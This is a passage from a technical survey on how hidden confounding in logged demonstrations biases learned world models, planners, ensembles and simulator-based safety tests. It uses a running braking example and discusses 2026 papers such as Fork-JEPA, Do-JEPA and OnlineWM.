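The estimated collision rates still depend on which logged moments engineers restore. If they choose moments without regard to what the driver did or what happened next, a pedestrian is present in 10% of them, and averaging the outcomes gives the correct collision rates of 1% with braking and 8% without. If they restore only moments in which the driver braked, a pedestrian is present in half, and the rates become 5% and 40%.

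Fork-JEPA could also preserve confounding because of how it combines its losses. In the braking example, braking lowers the collision rate by 7 percentage points in the forks, but the rate in the logged outcomes is 4 points higher with braking. A model that predicts from the history and action alone can't fit both. If it fits the collision rate with squared error and gives the fork loss a weight of 0.01, the weight Wu and colleagues used on Push-T and Cube, it would predict a rate of 4.4% with braking and 1.1% without, so braking would still look worse. A safer method would draw both actions at random, train the predictor on each branch's outcome, and leave out the logged outcomes.

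### Reference actions and chosen branches

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) also compares two runs from one saved state. One run uses an action and the other uses a reference action, which in most tests is to do nothing. The random-number generator is restored as well, so the runs share noise.

The control model is trained on the same images from both runs but without comparing them, so the experiment separates the effect of the comparison from that of the extra data. When LeWorldModel was fine-tuned on Push-T pairs, the error in predicted effects, measured in the model's own features, was 28% lower with the comparison than without it. On new pairs with actions drawn from the expert's distribution, it was 11% lower. But when a readout converted the features into block movement, the error on the new pairs in which the block moved was 3% higher with the comparison. Training on natural sequences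 of expert actions instead lowered the block-movement error by 13.5% on a matching test set.

In a simulated task where a robot finger pushes a block, the comparison lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20% when the test changed the block's mass and friction. But when the models trained from scratch, it raised the error in ordinary predictions by more than half. Fine-tuning an existing model nearly removed this increase and still lowered the error in predicted effects by 13%. Better effect predictions did not improve planning in the Push-T test, where the success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original planner's.

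One of Resani and Shi's synthetic tests shows why low prediction error isn't enough. The model with the lowest error had no representation of where the action entered. In this test, an action strikes one of four objects, and during training a hidden context makes three irrelevant variables vary with the action. A model trained to choose the one variable through which the action enters chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. When training also used the first variables to respond in each pair as labels, the model found the struck object in 99.95% of cases. This version also used a different setting that made its choice sharper, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

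Another method intervenes on the image by creating a "context twin", which keeps the state and action but changes something irrelevant. The model learns to give the same prediction for the original and its twin. In two training runs that received the physical state directly, this cut prediction error by 44% and 55% on a test that reversed a correlation between irrelevant variables and contact. With features learned from pixels, it made both ordinary predictions and predicted effects less accurate.

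*OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu et al., 2026) uses the model's current prediction errors to guide data collection. It trains an eight-billion-parameter video model while the model interacts with 32 copies of Minecraft. From the current state of each game, the simulator runs eight random action sequences of less than a second. The method scores each of these branches by the model's prediction error, then continues one for several more seconds. It chooses an easier branch when the scene is hard for the model to predict and a harder branch when the scene is easy. An additional loss trains the model to distinguish the chosen branch from the most similar-looking alternative.

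The main test checks whether both the movement and the change of view in the generated video match the command. The starting model got both right 24.0% of the time. Training on randomly collected data raised this to 35.6%, training on chosen branches raised it to 39.3%, and adding the further loss raised it to 42.5%. Always choosing the branch with the highest error did worse than random collection in a separate comparison (40.4% against 48.6%), and training was unstable.

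Choosing branches by prediction error is a form of selection on outcomes, because the error depends on what happened in the branch. Miao and colleagues don't discuss this risk. If collisions are rare and therefore hard to predict, a rule that favours large errors will over-represent them. The risk is probably small in Minecraft, where simple movements mostly have predictable results. Choosing the action before running it would avoid the problem.

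| | Intervention | Reported cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-JEPA | Two action blocks from one restored state | About 0.5–1% more steps and, on Push-T, 60% more training time | Forks alone add 2 to 10 points of planning success |
| Do-JEPA | An action and a reference action, with the same noise | Two runs per pair, with 10,000 pairs for Push-T | 28% lower effect error on Push-T than a control with the same data |
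| OnlineWM | One of eight random branches, chosen by prediction error | 32 simulators and 32 graphics processors for 3,000 training steps | 42.5% of commands followed, against 35.6% with random collection |

### Trials on physical systems

None of these three papers tests its method on a physical robot. People can put a mug back in the same place, but they can't restore every drop of water or the exact temperature of a motor. Resani and Shi warn that differences between real trials will be noisy and may be biased.

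Wu and colleagues simulated imperfect restoration by randomly shifting the start of one branch. In the world with four zones, when the typical shift was almost nine times the effect of the action, success fell only from 68% to 61%, but the error in predicted action effects rose from 0.22 to 6.66. On Push-T, noise of about 10% of the normal range of states lowered success from 94% to 78%, below the 92% that LeWorldModel reached without any forks.

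These shifts were unrelated to the action, so they should average out over enough pairs, but a shift that depends on the action would not. If the robot always tries the gentle tilt first and spills a little, the fast tilt always starts with less water, a bias that randomising the order would turn into noise.

The zone experiment also paired similar moments from the logs, without any restoration, and success was still between 59% and 66%. Pairing logged moments is risky with human demonstrators, because two moments can look the same even though the operator chose different actions in response to something off camera.

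Software can avoid the need for resets by adding a small random movement to each of the operator's commands. In the box example, the stored random force can serve as an instrument. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 then takes at least 1,600 pushes when the random part has size σ = 0.5, and 160,000 when σ = 0.05. At one push every ten seconds, the first takes about four and a half hours and the second more than 440 hours. Small perturbations are safer, but they require more pushes and show only the effects of actions close to the operator's. Fork-JEPA's results also depended on how much the two actions in each Push-T fork differed. Success was only 66% at a quarter of the usual difference and 80% at four times the usual difference.

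Safety rules can bring confounding back. Suppose software randomly decides whether a car brakes, but a safety driver takes over whenever the car is about to continue towards a pedestrian hidden from the model. The remaining recordings of not braking contain no such pedestrians, so not braking looks safe. A rule that forbids dangerous actions using only the model's input doesn't cause this bias. The effects of the forbidden actions remain unknown, but the input identifies the situations in which they were forbidden. If a safety driver is necessary, the log should include every assigned action and every takeover.

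A planner's own trials are another source of unconfounded data if it chooses actions based only on the model's history. They also cover the situations its plans lead to. Yu points out that a planner can reach situations outside the logs' range, even when the logs identify every effect within it, and recommends correcting the model as new data arrive. The planner must still sometimes choose at random to keep its actions varied. Combining such trials with confounded logs, as Gasse and colleagues do, can reduce the number of trials needed. Asking an expert what to do can't replace trials, because the answer doesn't show what other actions would cause.

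In a simulator, engineers can run dangerous actions and restore earlier states, but the results describe the simulated world. Even with perfect physics, engineers have to choose how often each hidden situation occurs. If pedestrians wait in 1% of simulated scenes instead of 10%, the collision rates are 0.1% and 0.8% instead of 1% and 8%. Real logs can sometimes supply the right frequency. Braking doesn't make pedestrians appear, so the logs give the correct overall share of moments in which one steps out, even though the shares after each action are wrong.

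Some effects should transfer from a simulator more easily than others. Turning a camera changes the view in much the same way everywhere, while friction and contact vary more between a simulator and a real table. Miao and colleagues gave their Minecraft-trained model images from other settings, and in the scenes they show, it followed camera commands better than the starting model. This test doesn't cover friction or contact.

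### Designing the collection of demonstrations

Most robot data will probably still come from people trying to complete tasks. Engineers can make these recordings more informative by changing what operators see or what the software records.

The first option is to show operators only the views that the model will receive. This removes confounding by anything they would otherwise see off camera, but not by what they feel through the controls, hear in the room, or remember from before the model's history begins. If the operator saw all three recorded views and the model receives only one, the model can still be confounded. The restriction also makes some tasks harder, such as inserting a plug out of sight of the robot's cameras, and it doesn't make operators vary their actions.

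Engineers can record more of the information operators act on, for example with a side camera or a force sensor, while the operators work normally. Engineers can then adjust for this information, but doing so leaves less variation in the action. If the operator always closes the gripper when the side view shows a cup between its fingers, the logs contain no examples of what happens when the gripper stays open around a cup.

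Engineers can address both problems near the operator's usual action by adding a random part to each command and logging it. The software should store both the operator's command c and the action a that it sends to the robot. The command then serves as the intended action in Rezende and colleagues' method, and engineers can average over commands in the same way. For a given history and command, the action varies only because of the random part. Human operators don't have to explain their intentions, because the software receives the command before changing it.

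In the braking example, suppose the software occasionally does the opposite of what the driver commands. When the driver commands braking, the collision rate is 5% if the car brakes and 40% if it doesn't. When the driver doesn't command braking, the rates are about 0.1% and 1%. Weighting these by how often the driver gives each command (18% and 82%) yields the correct collision rates of 1% with braking and 8% without. The method's use on a real road is limited because it requires trials in which the car ignores a driver who is trying to brake, and 40% of those end in a collision. Adding small random movements to a robot's hand is much safer, but the method then covers only actions close to every command the operator might have given after that history.

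| Measure | Hidden confounding | Missing actions | Selection on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show operators only the model's views | Removes what they would see elsewhere | Remain | Remains |
| Record more of what they use | Removes what the recording covers | Remain, and may increase | Remains |
| Add and log a random part | Removes it for actions within reach of the random part | Fills gaps near the usual action | Remains |
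| Keep every attempt, including failures | Remains | Remain | Removes it |

Two of these measures, restricting the operator's view and keeping every attempt, let engineers train the model as usual. If engineers instead use extra recordings or logged commands, the model must take them as additional inputs. At each step of a plan, it must then predict what the extra sensor would show, or what the operator would have commanded, and average over the possibilities.

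## What confounding does to planning and safety tests

A planner compares forecasts for many candidate actions and carries out the one with the best forecast, so it tends to pick an action whose forecast is too good. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calculates how large this effect is when the errors are random. The planner minimises a predicted cost, which is the real cost plus an error:

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

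Suppose the errors average zero, don't depend on the real costs, and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With N candidates, the real cost of the chosen action then exceeds the lowest available cost by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average. If the candidates' real costs are about equal and the errors are independent and Gaussian, the chosen action's predicted cost is below its real cost by about σ√(2 log N), or 3.7σ for the 800 candidates V-JEPA 2-AC used. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. An error that all candidates share doesn't change the choice.

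*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the effect doesn't depend on how the planner searches. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) likewise found that several planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 with thirty-step plans. A planner that used the model's gradients was not clearly worse than the others. Some overestimation was expected, however, because the value estimate in these tests is deliberately high.

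Confounding causes errors that depend systematically on the action, so a planner can choose badly even between two candidates. In the braking example, the confounded model overstates the collision risk of braking by 4 percentage points and understates the risk of not braking by 7. Together, these errors favour not braking by 11 points. Braking is actually safer by only 7 points, so the planner doesn't brake. The predicted collision risk of not braking is about 0.01, but the true risk is 0.08. Braking would have reduced it to 0.01.

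Generating more videos per action would only give more precise estimates of the wrong rates. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* found a similar limit with missing actions, which also cause systematic errors. When demonstrators departed from their default action in 5% of clips, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18, but when they departed from it in only 0.5% of clips, regret stopped improving after 16 candidates.

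Searching a wider range of actions can make the planner's results worse. In the box-pushing example, the model learned a slope of −0.6 when the true slope was 1. Suppose the planner's objective is to move the box as far as possible. If it can change the push by up to one unit from the average, it pushes one unit more gently. The model predicts that the box will go 0.6 units farther than average, but it goes one unit less than average. If the planner can change the push by up to three units, the predicted gain is 1.8 units and the actual result is a loss of 3.

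Forecasts can also mislead planners in models without any known confounder. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) fixed the start and end of a recorded step and searched for a nearby action that, according to the model, explained the end point better than the recorded action. When they ran both actions in the simulator, the alternative ended farther from the recorded end point. A planner with that end point as its goal would have chosen the worse action. Training with a penalty for such cases raised planning success in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points.

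That penalty wouldn't correct the braking model. It applies when another action explains the recorded outcome better than the recorded action does. In the braking logs, the recorded action helps predict whether a pedestrian appears, so the confounded model already avoids the penalty.

### Self-delusion

A model can make a related mistake about actions that the planner has already chosen. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and explain it with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

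The model predicts the expert's results perfectly, because the expert always opens the box with the prize. But if a system using the model picks a box at random, the model still predicts the prize with probability 1, whichever box it picks. The true probability is 1/2. If the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, a planner using this model would turn down a guaranteed 0.9 for a gamble worth 0 on average.

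The correction is to treat the system's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the opened box and o what was in it. The two ways of updating beliefs about θ are

after the expert's action: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

after the system's own action: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The second line drops p(a | θ), the evidence about θ from the choice of action. The system can still learn from the action's outcome, but not from the fact that it took the action.

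Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to observational confounding, though they also call θ a confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats their delusion as a case of hidden confounding. The footnote makes sense if one separates what the data determine from how a system uses its model. If the records include the prize's location, and the expert sometimes opens the wrong box, the data determine the effect of opening either box. A system that has learned these effects can still delude itself in a new game where it can't see the location, if it treats its own choice as the expert's. Dropping p(a | θ) prevents this without new data.

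That fix isn't available if nobody recorded the location, because the system has no p(o | θ, a) to use. Ortega and colleagues note that a model of only the visible variables can't give the result of an intervention unless the causal structure is known. A world model trained on video that omits the demonstrator's reasons is usually in this position, so it has both problems. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends first learning a task's structure from existing data, which takes most of the data, and then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of further training on the correct distribution.

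Some systems avoid searching over actions by having the model predict which action usually preceded a good outcome. Ortega and colleagues warn that this is also delusive, because choosing a goal is itself an action and gives no information about the hidden state. In the braking logs, the driver braked in 18% of all moments but in only 17.4% of those that ended without a collision. A system that conditions on "no collision" and copies the matching actions would therefore brake slightly less often than the driver did, and it would lack the driver's information about where the pedestrians are.

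### Self-delusion over several steps

Long plans give a model more opportunities to make this mistake. Suppose a pedestrian stays out of the camera's view for three successive decisions, and the driver in the logs makes each one with the same probabilities as before. Now a planner chooses the actions instead. After each choice, a model trained on the logs updates the probability of a pedestrian as if the driver had made it:

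| Choices so far | Model's probability if the car braked each time | Model's probability if it never braked | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.14% | 10% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.015% | 10% |

The longer the car continues without braking, the safer the model predicts it will be to continue. This also happens on the road, because the model's input history includes the car's past actions.

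Randomising only the latest action doesn't solve this. Suppose engineers let software choose the next action at random in logged moments when the driver has just chosen not to brake. A pedestrian is waiting in only 1.2% of these moments, because the driver would usually have braked for one. The collision rates are about 0.1% with braking and 1% without. These figures are correct for a car that an informed driver has controlled until now. If a planner made the first choice, a pedestrian is still waiting in 10% of cases, and the rates are 1% with braking and 8% without. Both histories contain the same frames and the same first action, so the model can't distinguish them.

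The model ranks the actions correctly here but underestimates the benefit of braking. If the planner treats the delay from braking as equal to 2 percentage points of collision risk, it won't brake, because the model predicts a reduction of only 0.9 points when the real reduction is 7.

Planning a sequence of actions requires p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, do(a₁, …, aₜ)), where every action is imposed. Engineers can estimate this distribution by randomising every action from the point where the hidden variable begins to matter, or by recording the driver's command at each step and averaging over those commands. Randomising only the latest action is enough if the hidden variable changes at random at every step, like the swamp cells in Huang and colleagues' maze, because earlier actions then carry no information about its present value.

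### Ensembles

Engineers often train several models and distrust predictions on which the models disagree. This detects errors that vary from model to model, but confounding gives every model trained on the same logs the same error. Suppose each model estimates collision rates from its own sample of the braking logs. With 1,000 moments per sample, the estimates for not braking have a standard deviation of about 0.34 percentage points around the biased value of 1%, so the true rate of 8% is about 20 standard deviations away. With 100,000 moments, the standard deviation falls to 0.034 points and the true rate is about 200 standard deviations away, so more data make the models' estimates agree more closely on the wrong value.

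In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) separate three kinds of uncertainty about an action's value, which come from chance in the world, limited data, and variation between causal explanations that fit the same logs. They call the third kind delphic uncertainty and prove that the total variance is the sum of the three. Delphic uncertainty remains even with unlimited data and no chance events.

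To estimate it, they train several models with a hidden variable, using different architectures and different assumptions about that variable, and penalise actions whose estimated values differ between the models. This improved policies on a simulated sepsis task and on medical records. The result depends on which explanations the training finds. For example, the three models that fit the braking logs equally well give collision rates of 1%, 1.8% and 5% for imposed braking and 8%, 1.6% and 1% for not braking. Averaged over all three, braking is safer (2.6% against 3.5%). Without the first model, which is the true one, not braking appears safer (1.3% against 3.4%). The penalty would then make the mistake worse, because the two remaining models' estimates differ more for braking than for not braking.

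In recent tests, ensembles often underestimated even the errors they are designed to detect. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a model that uses five prediction heads to simulate a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the heads is meant to indicate the likely error, but the squared error one step ahead was 174 times what the disagreement implied. One reason is that the heads share 89% of their parameters. Five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps, but still far too confident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) explains that disagreement can at best measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, not whether the type of model is adequate.

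*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement helped rank a model's errors near the training data but became less reliable farther away. This is a serious limitation for a planner, which may propose actions far from the data.

Hansen and Wang report better results with three other signals: how much the predicted features change when the model turns them into an image and back, how much the prediction still changes late in generation, and how much it varies with the random seed. On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of the predicted video. The test used recorded actions, so it covers ordinary prediction errors, not confounding. In the braking example, variation between seeds would be largest for braking, because a pedestrian appears in half of the braking videos. A planner that avoided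 such variation would have another reason not to brake.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model that makes a wrong forecast and a planner that ignores a warning about the forecast. When confounding makes a forecast wrong, the planner may receive no warning.

### Penalties for unfamiliar actions, and held-out logs

A second common safeguard keeps the planner close to what demonstrators did. The main planner in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* multiplies the demonstrator's probability of each action by a factor that grows with its predicted value:

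π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(predicted value / β)

The larger β is, the more closely the planner follows the demonstrator's action frequencies rather than the model's predictions. This penalty reduces errors caused by actions missing from the logs, but in the braking example both actions appear in the logs. With a very large β, the planner behaves like a cloned policy and has the same collision rate, 6.7%. As β shrinks, the planner brakes less and the rate rises to 8%, so no penalty strength gives a rate below 6.7%. With an unconfounded model, a weaker penalty would lower the rate towards 1%.

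The paper's other pessimistic methods score each action by a lower estimate of its value. With unusual actions in 5% of clips, a lower bound from ten world models gave an average regret of 0.236, compared with 0.257 for a single standard model. In the simulated table task, when unusual actions made up 0.5% of clips, collecting 300 more clips where the model was most uncertain helped no more than collecting 300 more from the same demonstrator. All these tests assume no hidden confounding.

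Checking predictions against held-out logs can favour the wrong model, as the box-pushing example showed. On new braking logs from the same driver, a model with the correct interventional collision rates would have a 26% higher mean squared error than the confounded model.

A model can also score well on prediction but get the effects of actions wrong when its training data aren't confounded. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model trained to predict rewards, on a simulated running robot. The largest version predicted rewards almost as well as any other, but it was the worst at predicting how actions change the robot's movement, and its planning performance collapsed. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model on one task.

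Vakalis then tested three LeWorldModel networks more directly, by applying different actions from the same simulator state and comparing the real changes in the robot's speed with the predicted ones. The speed could be recovered from the features of real images, but after five steps the predicted effects of actions were less accurate than predicting no effect. The features as a whole moved in nearly the right direction, but the change in the part that represents speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the true change. Another type of model, PreJEPA, did not show this severe failure, so not all world models have it. The test would also expose confounding if the hidden variable's values occurred in the restored states as often as they naturally do, because it compares predictions with the effects of imposed actions instead of logged ones.

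### Testing policies in a learned simulator

Developers also use world models to test policies before deployment. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to them. If the simulator has learned the confounded braking rates, it gives these results:

| Policy | Collisions in the simulator | Collisions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 1.0% | 8.0% |
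| Brakes at random in 18% of moments | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Always brakes | 5.0% | 1.0% |

With a limit of 2%, the test would pass both unsafe policies and fail the safe one. The policy that brakes at random looks exactly as safe as the driver in the logs, because the simulator makes pedestrians appear when the policy brakes, as if the policy were braking for them. A policy trained in this simulator would learn not to brake.

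Developers report that they already use such tests. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate camera and lidar data for its driverless cars. Among other uses, it describes testing whether a car that yielded could safely have driven "more confidently" instead. As with the question of whether a driver could have avoided braking, the answer can be too optimistic if the model's input omits the reason for yielding.

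Waymo has an advantage over companies that learn from human drivers because its own software chooses the actions, so it can record everything the software used. Confounding can still enter if the world model receives a shorter history or less detail than the driving software did. The base model also learned from a large collection of other videos, where the reasons for people's actions are mostly unrecorded. In addition to simulation, Waymo uses a separate system in the car to check each trajectory before the car follows it, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

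NVIDIA presents its OmniDreams model as a way to test driving policies in rare, dangerous situations before deployment. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how OmniDreams generates what the sensors would show within AlpaSim, a driving simulator whose other parts control traffic and physics. This design should reduce the effect of confounding, because the video model doesn't determine whether a pedestrian steps out. But if the traffic component was trained on logs, it could have a similar bias.

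*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the most thorough comparisons of simulated and real robot tests. The team fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot data and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Each version attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in eight-second generated videos and on real robots. Including further tests with new objects and backgrounds, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

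That underestimate is weak evidence against one form of confounding. If operators closed the gripper only when they could see the cup was in place, a confounded model would tend to show too many successful grasps. But generated videos also contained other errors, such as objects appearing from nowhere, which may have hidden this bias. The team gave the model views from four cameras to reduce the effect of partial observation, which should also reduce confounding.

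The team also searched for unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to images of real scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on it. The team then reproduced both behaviours on a real robot with props.

A hazard confirmed in this way is real, however biased the simulator is. A test that finds no hazard is less informative. If operators reached for a block near someone's hand only when they could tell that the person was about to move the hand away, a model trained on their recordings would tend to show the hand moving away whenever the robot reached, so an unsafe policy would pass the test.

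### What agreement with real rankings shows

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports even closer agreement than the Gemini team did. Across eight robot policies, its world model's scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. *PolaRiS* (2025) found much weaker agreement when it tested another video model, Ctrl-World, in more varied scenes. For each policy, it compared real success rates with those of every policy that Ctrl-World ranked on the wrong side of it, and took the largest difference. The average across policies was 22 percentage points. Ctrl-World often generated unrealistic videos when the robot touched objects, so its errors may not have come from confounding.

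High correlations between simulated and real scores are good evidence that a simulator can compare policies like those in the test. As *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out, the agreement may not hold for a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. If eight policies brake equally often and differ only in how well they steer, a confounded simulator could rank them perfectly and still give the best collision score to a ninth policy that never brakes.

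Rankings by success rate also reveal little about rare accidents. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says a simulator should preserve the real ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks, but its main measure is the correlation between success rates. Suppose a policy causes a collision in 0.8% of real trials but only 0.1% of simulated ones. A set of 80 real trials would contain no collisions more than half the time, so the comparison would probably miss the difference.

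### When the bias does little harm

A planner still picks the best action despite confounding if the errors are too small to change which action ranks first. In the braking example, the ranking is wrong because the driver notices most hidden pedestrians. If the driver braked for fewer than about 58% of them, braking would correctly look safer in the logs.

A correct ranking of actions is enough to maximize an outcome but not to hit a specific target. If the operator's push varies more (σ = 2), the slope learned from the box-pushing logs is 0.6 instead of the true 1. A planner told to push the box as far as possible will still correctly push as hard as it can. But a planner told to move the box exactly one unit beyond the average will choose a push 1.67 units above average and overshoot the target by 0.67 units.

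Replanning can limit the damage, because the planner can respond once the pedestrian is visible. If braking at that point prevents three quarters of the collisions, a car that never brakes earlier has a collision rate of 2% instead of 8%. This works only if planning is fast and the mistake can still be corrected. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to compute an action, and a robot can't put spilled water back into a mug. Replanning also doesn't fix self-delusion while the pedestrian remains hidden, because the car's own earlier actions are part of each new history.

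Better sensors help when they record what the demonstrator responded to. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are sometimes rich enough to reveal the hidden factor, which limits the delusion. More views of the road don't help if the driver was reacting to a sound.

Staying near demonstrated behaviour works best when an informed person is still in control. If a planner makes only small changes to the commands of an operator who can see the pedestrian, it keeps most of the benefit of the operator's knowledge. It loses that benefit if it copies only how often the operator brakes.

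### What robust behaviour implies

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the claim that an agent must have learned the correct causes if it copes with many new situations. In its setting, an agent makes a decision from partial observations and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or changing it at random, and tells the agent what has changed.

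Theorem 1 states that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all decision tasks of this type, provided that the best decision depends on the environment. Theorem 2 covers nearly optimal agents, whose choices determine an approximate causal model. When the shortfall in utility is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Theorem 3 gives the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

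The proof works by locating the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the braking example, suppose the delay from braking is as bad as a 14-percentage-point increase in collision risk. Braking lowers the risk by 70 points if a pedestrian is waiting, so braking is worthwhile when the probability that one is waiting is above 20%. Researchers place a pedestrian in a randomly chosen share of scenes, leave the rest unchanged, and tell the agent the share. An optimal agent starts to brake when the share passes about 11%. Since 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.10 ≈ 0.20, the researchers can work out that pedestrians are waiting in 10% of unchanged scenes, even if the agent never states this probability.

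The theorems don't imply that training on logs produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. Together with their theorems, this means no amount of training on confounded logs alone can guarantee the required robustness.

The theorems also require good decisions after changes to every relevant variable, which is far more than any benchmark tests. Good results after a few changes may reveal only part of the causal structure. Theorems 1 and 2 do not cover tasks in which the decision affects the utility by changing the environment, as a robot's movements do, although Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such tasks. The changes also have to be real, because a policy tested against thousands of variations generated by a confounded world model can do well in all of them by adapting to the model's errors.
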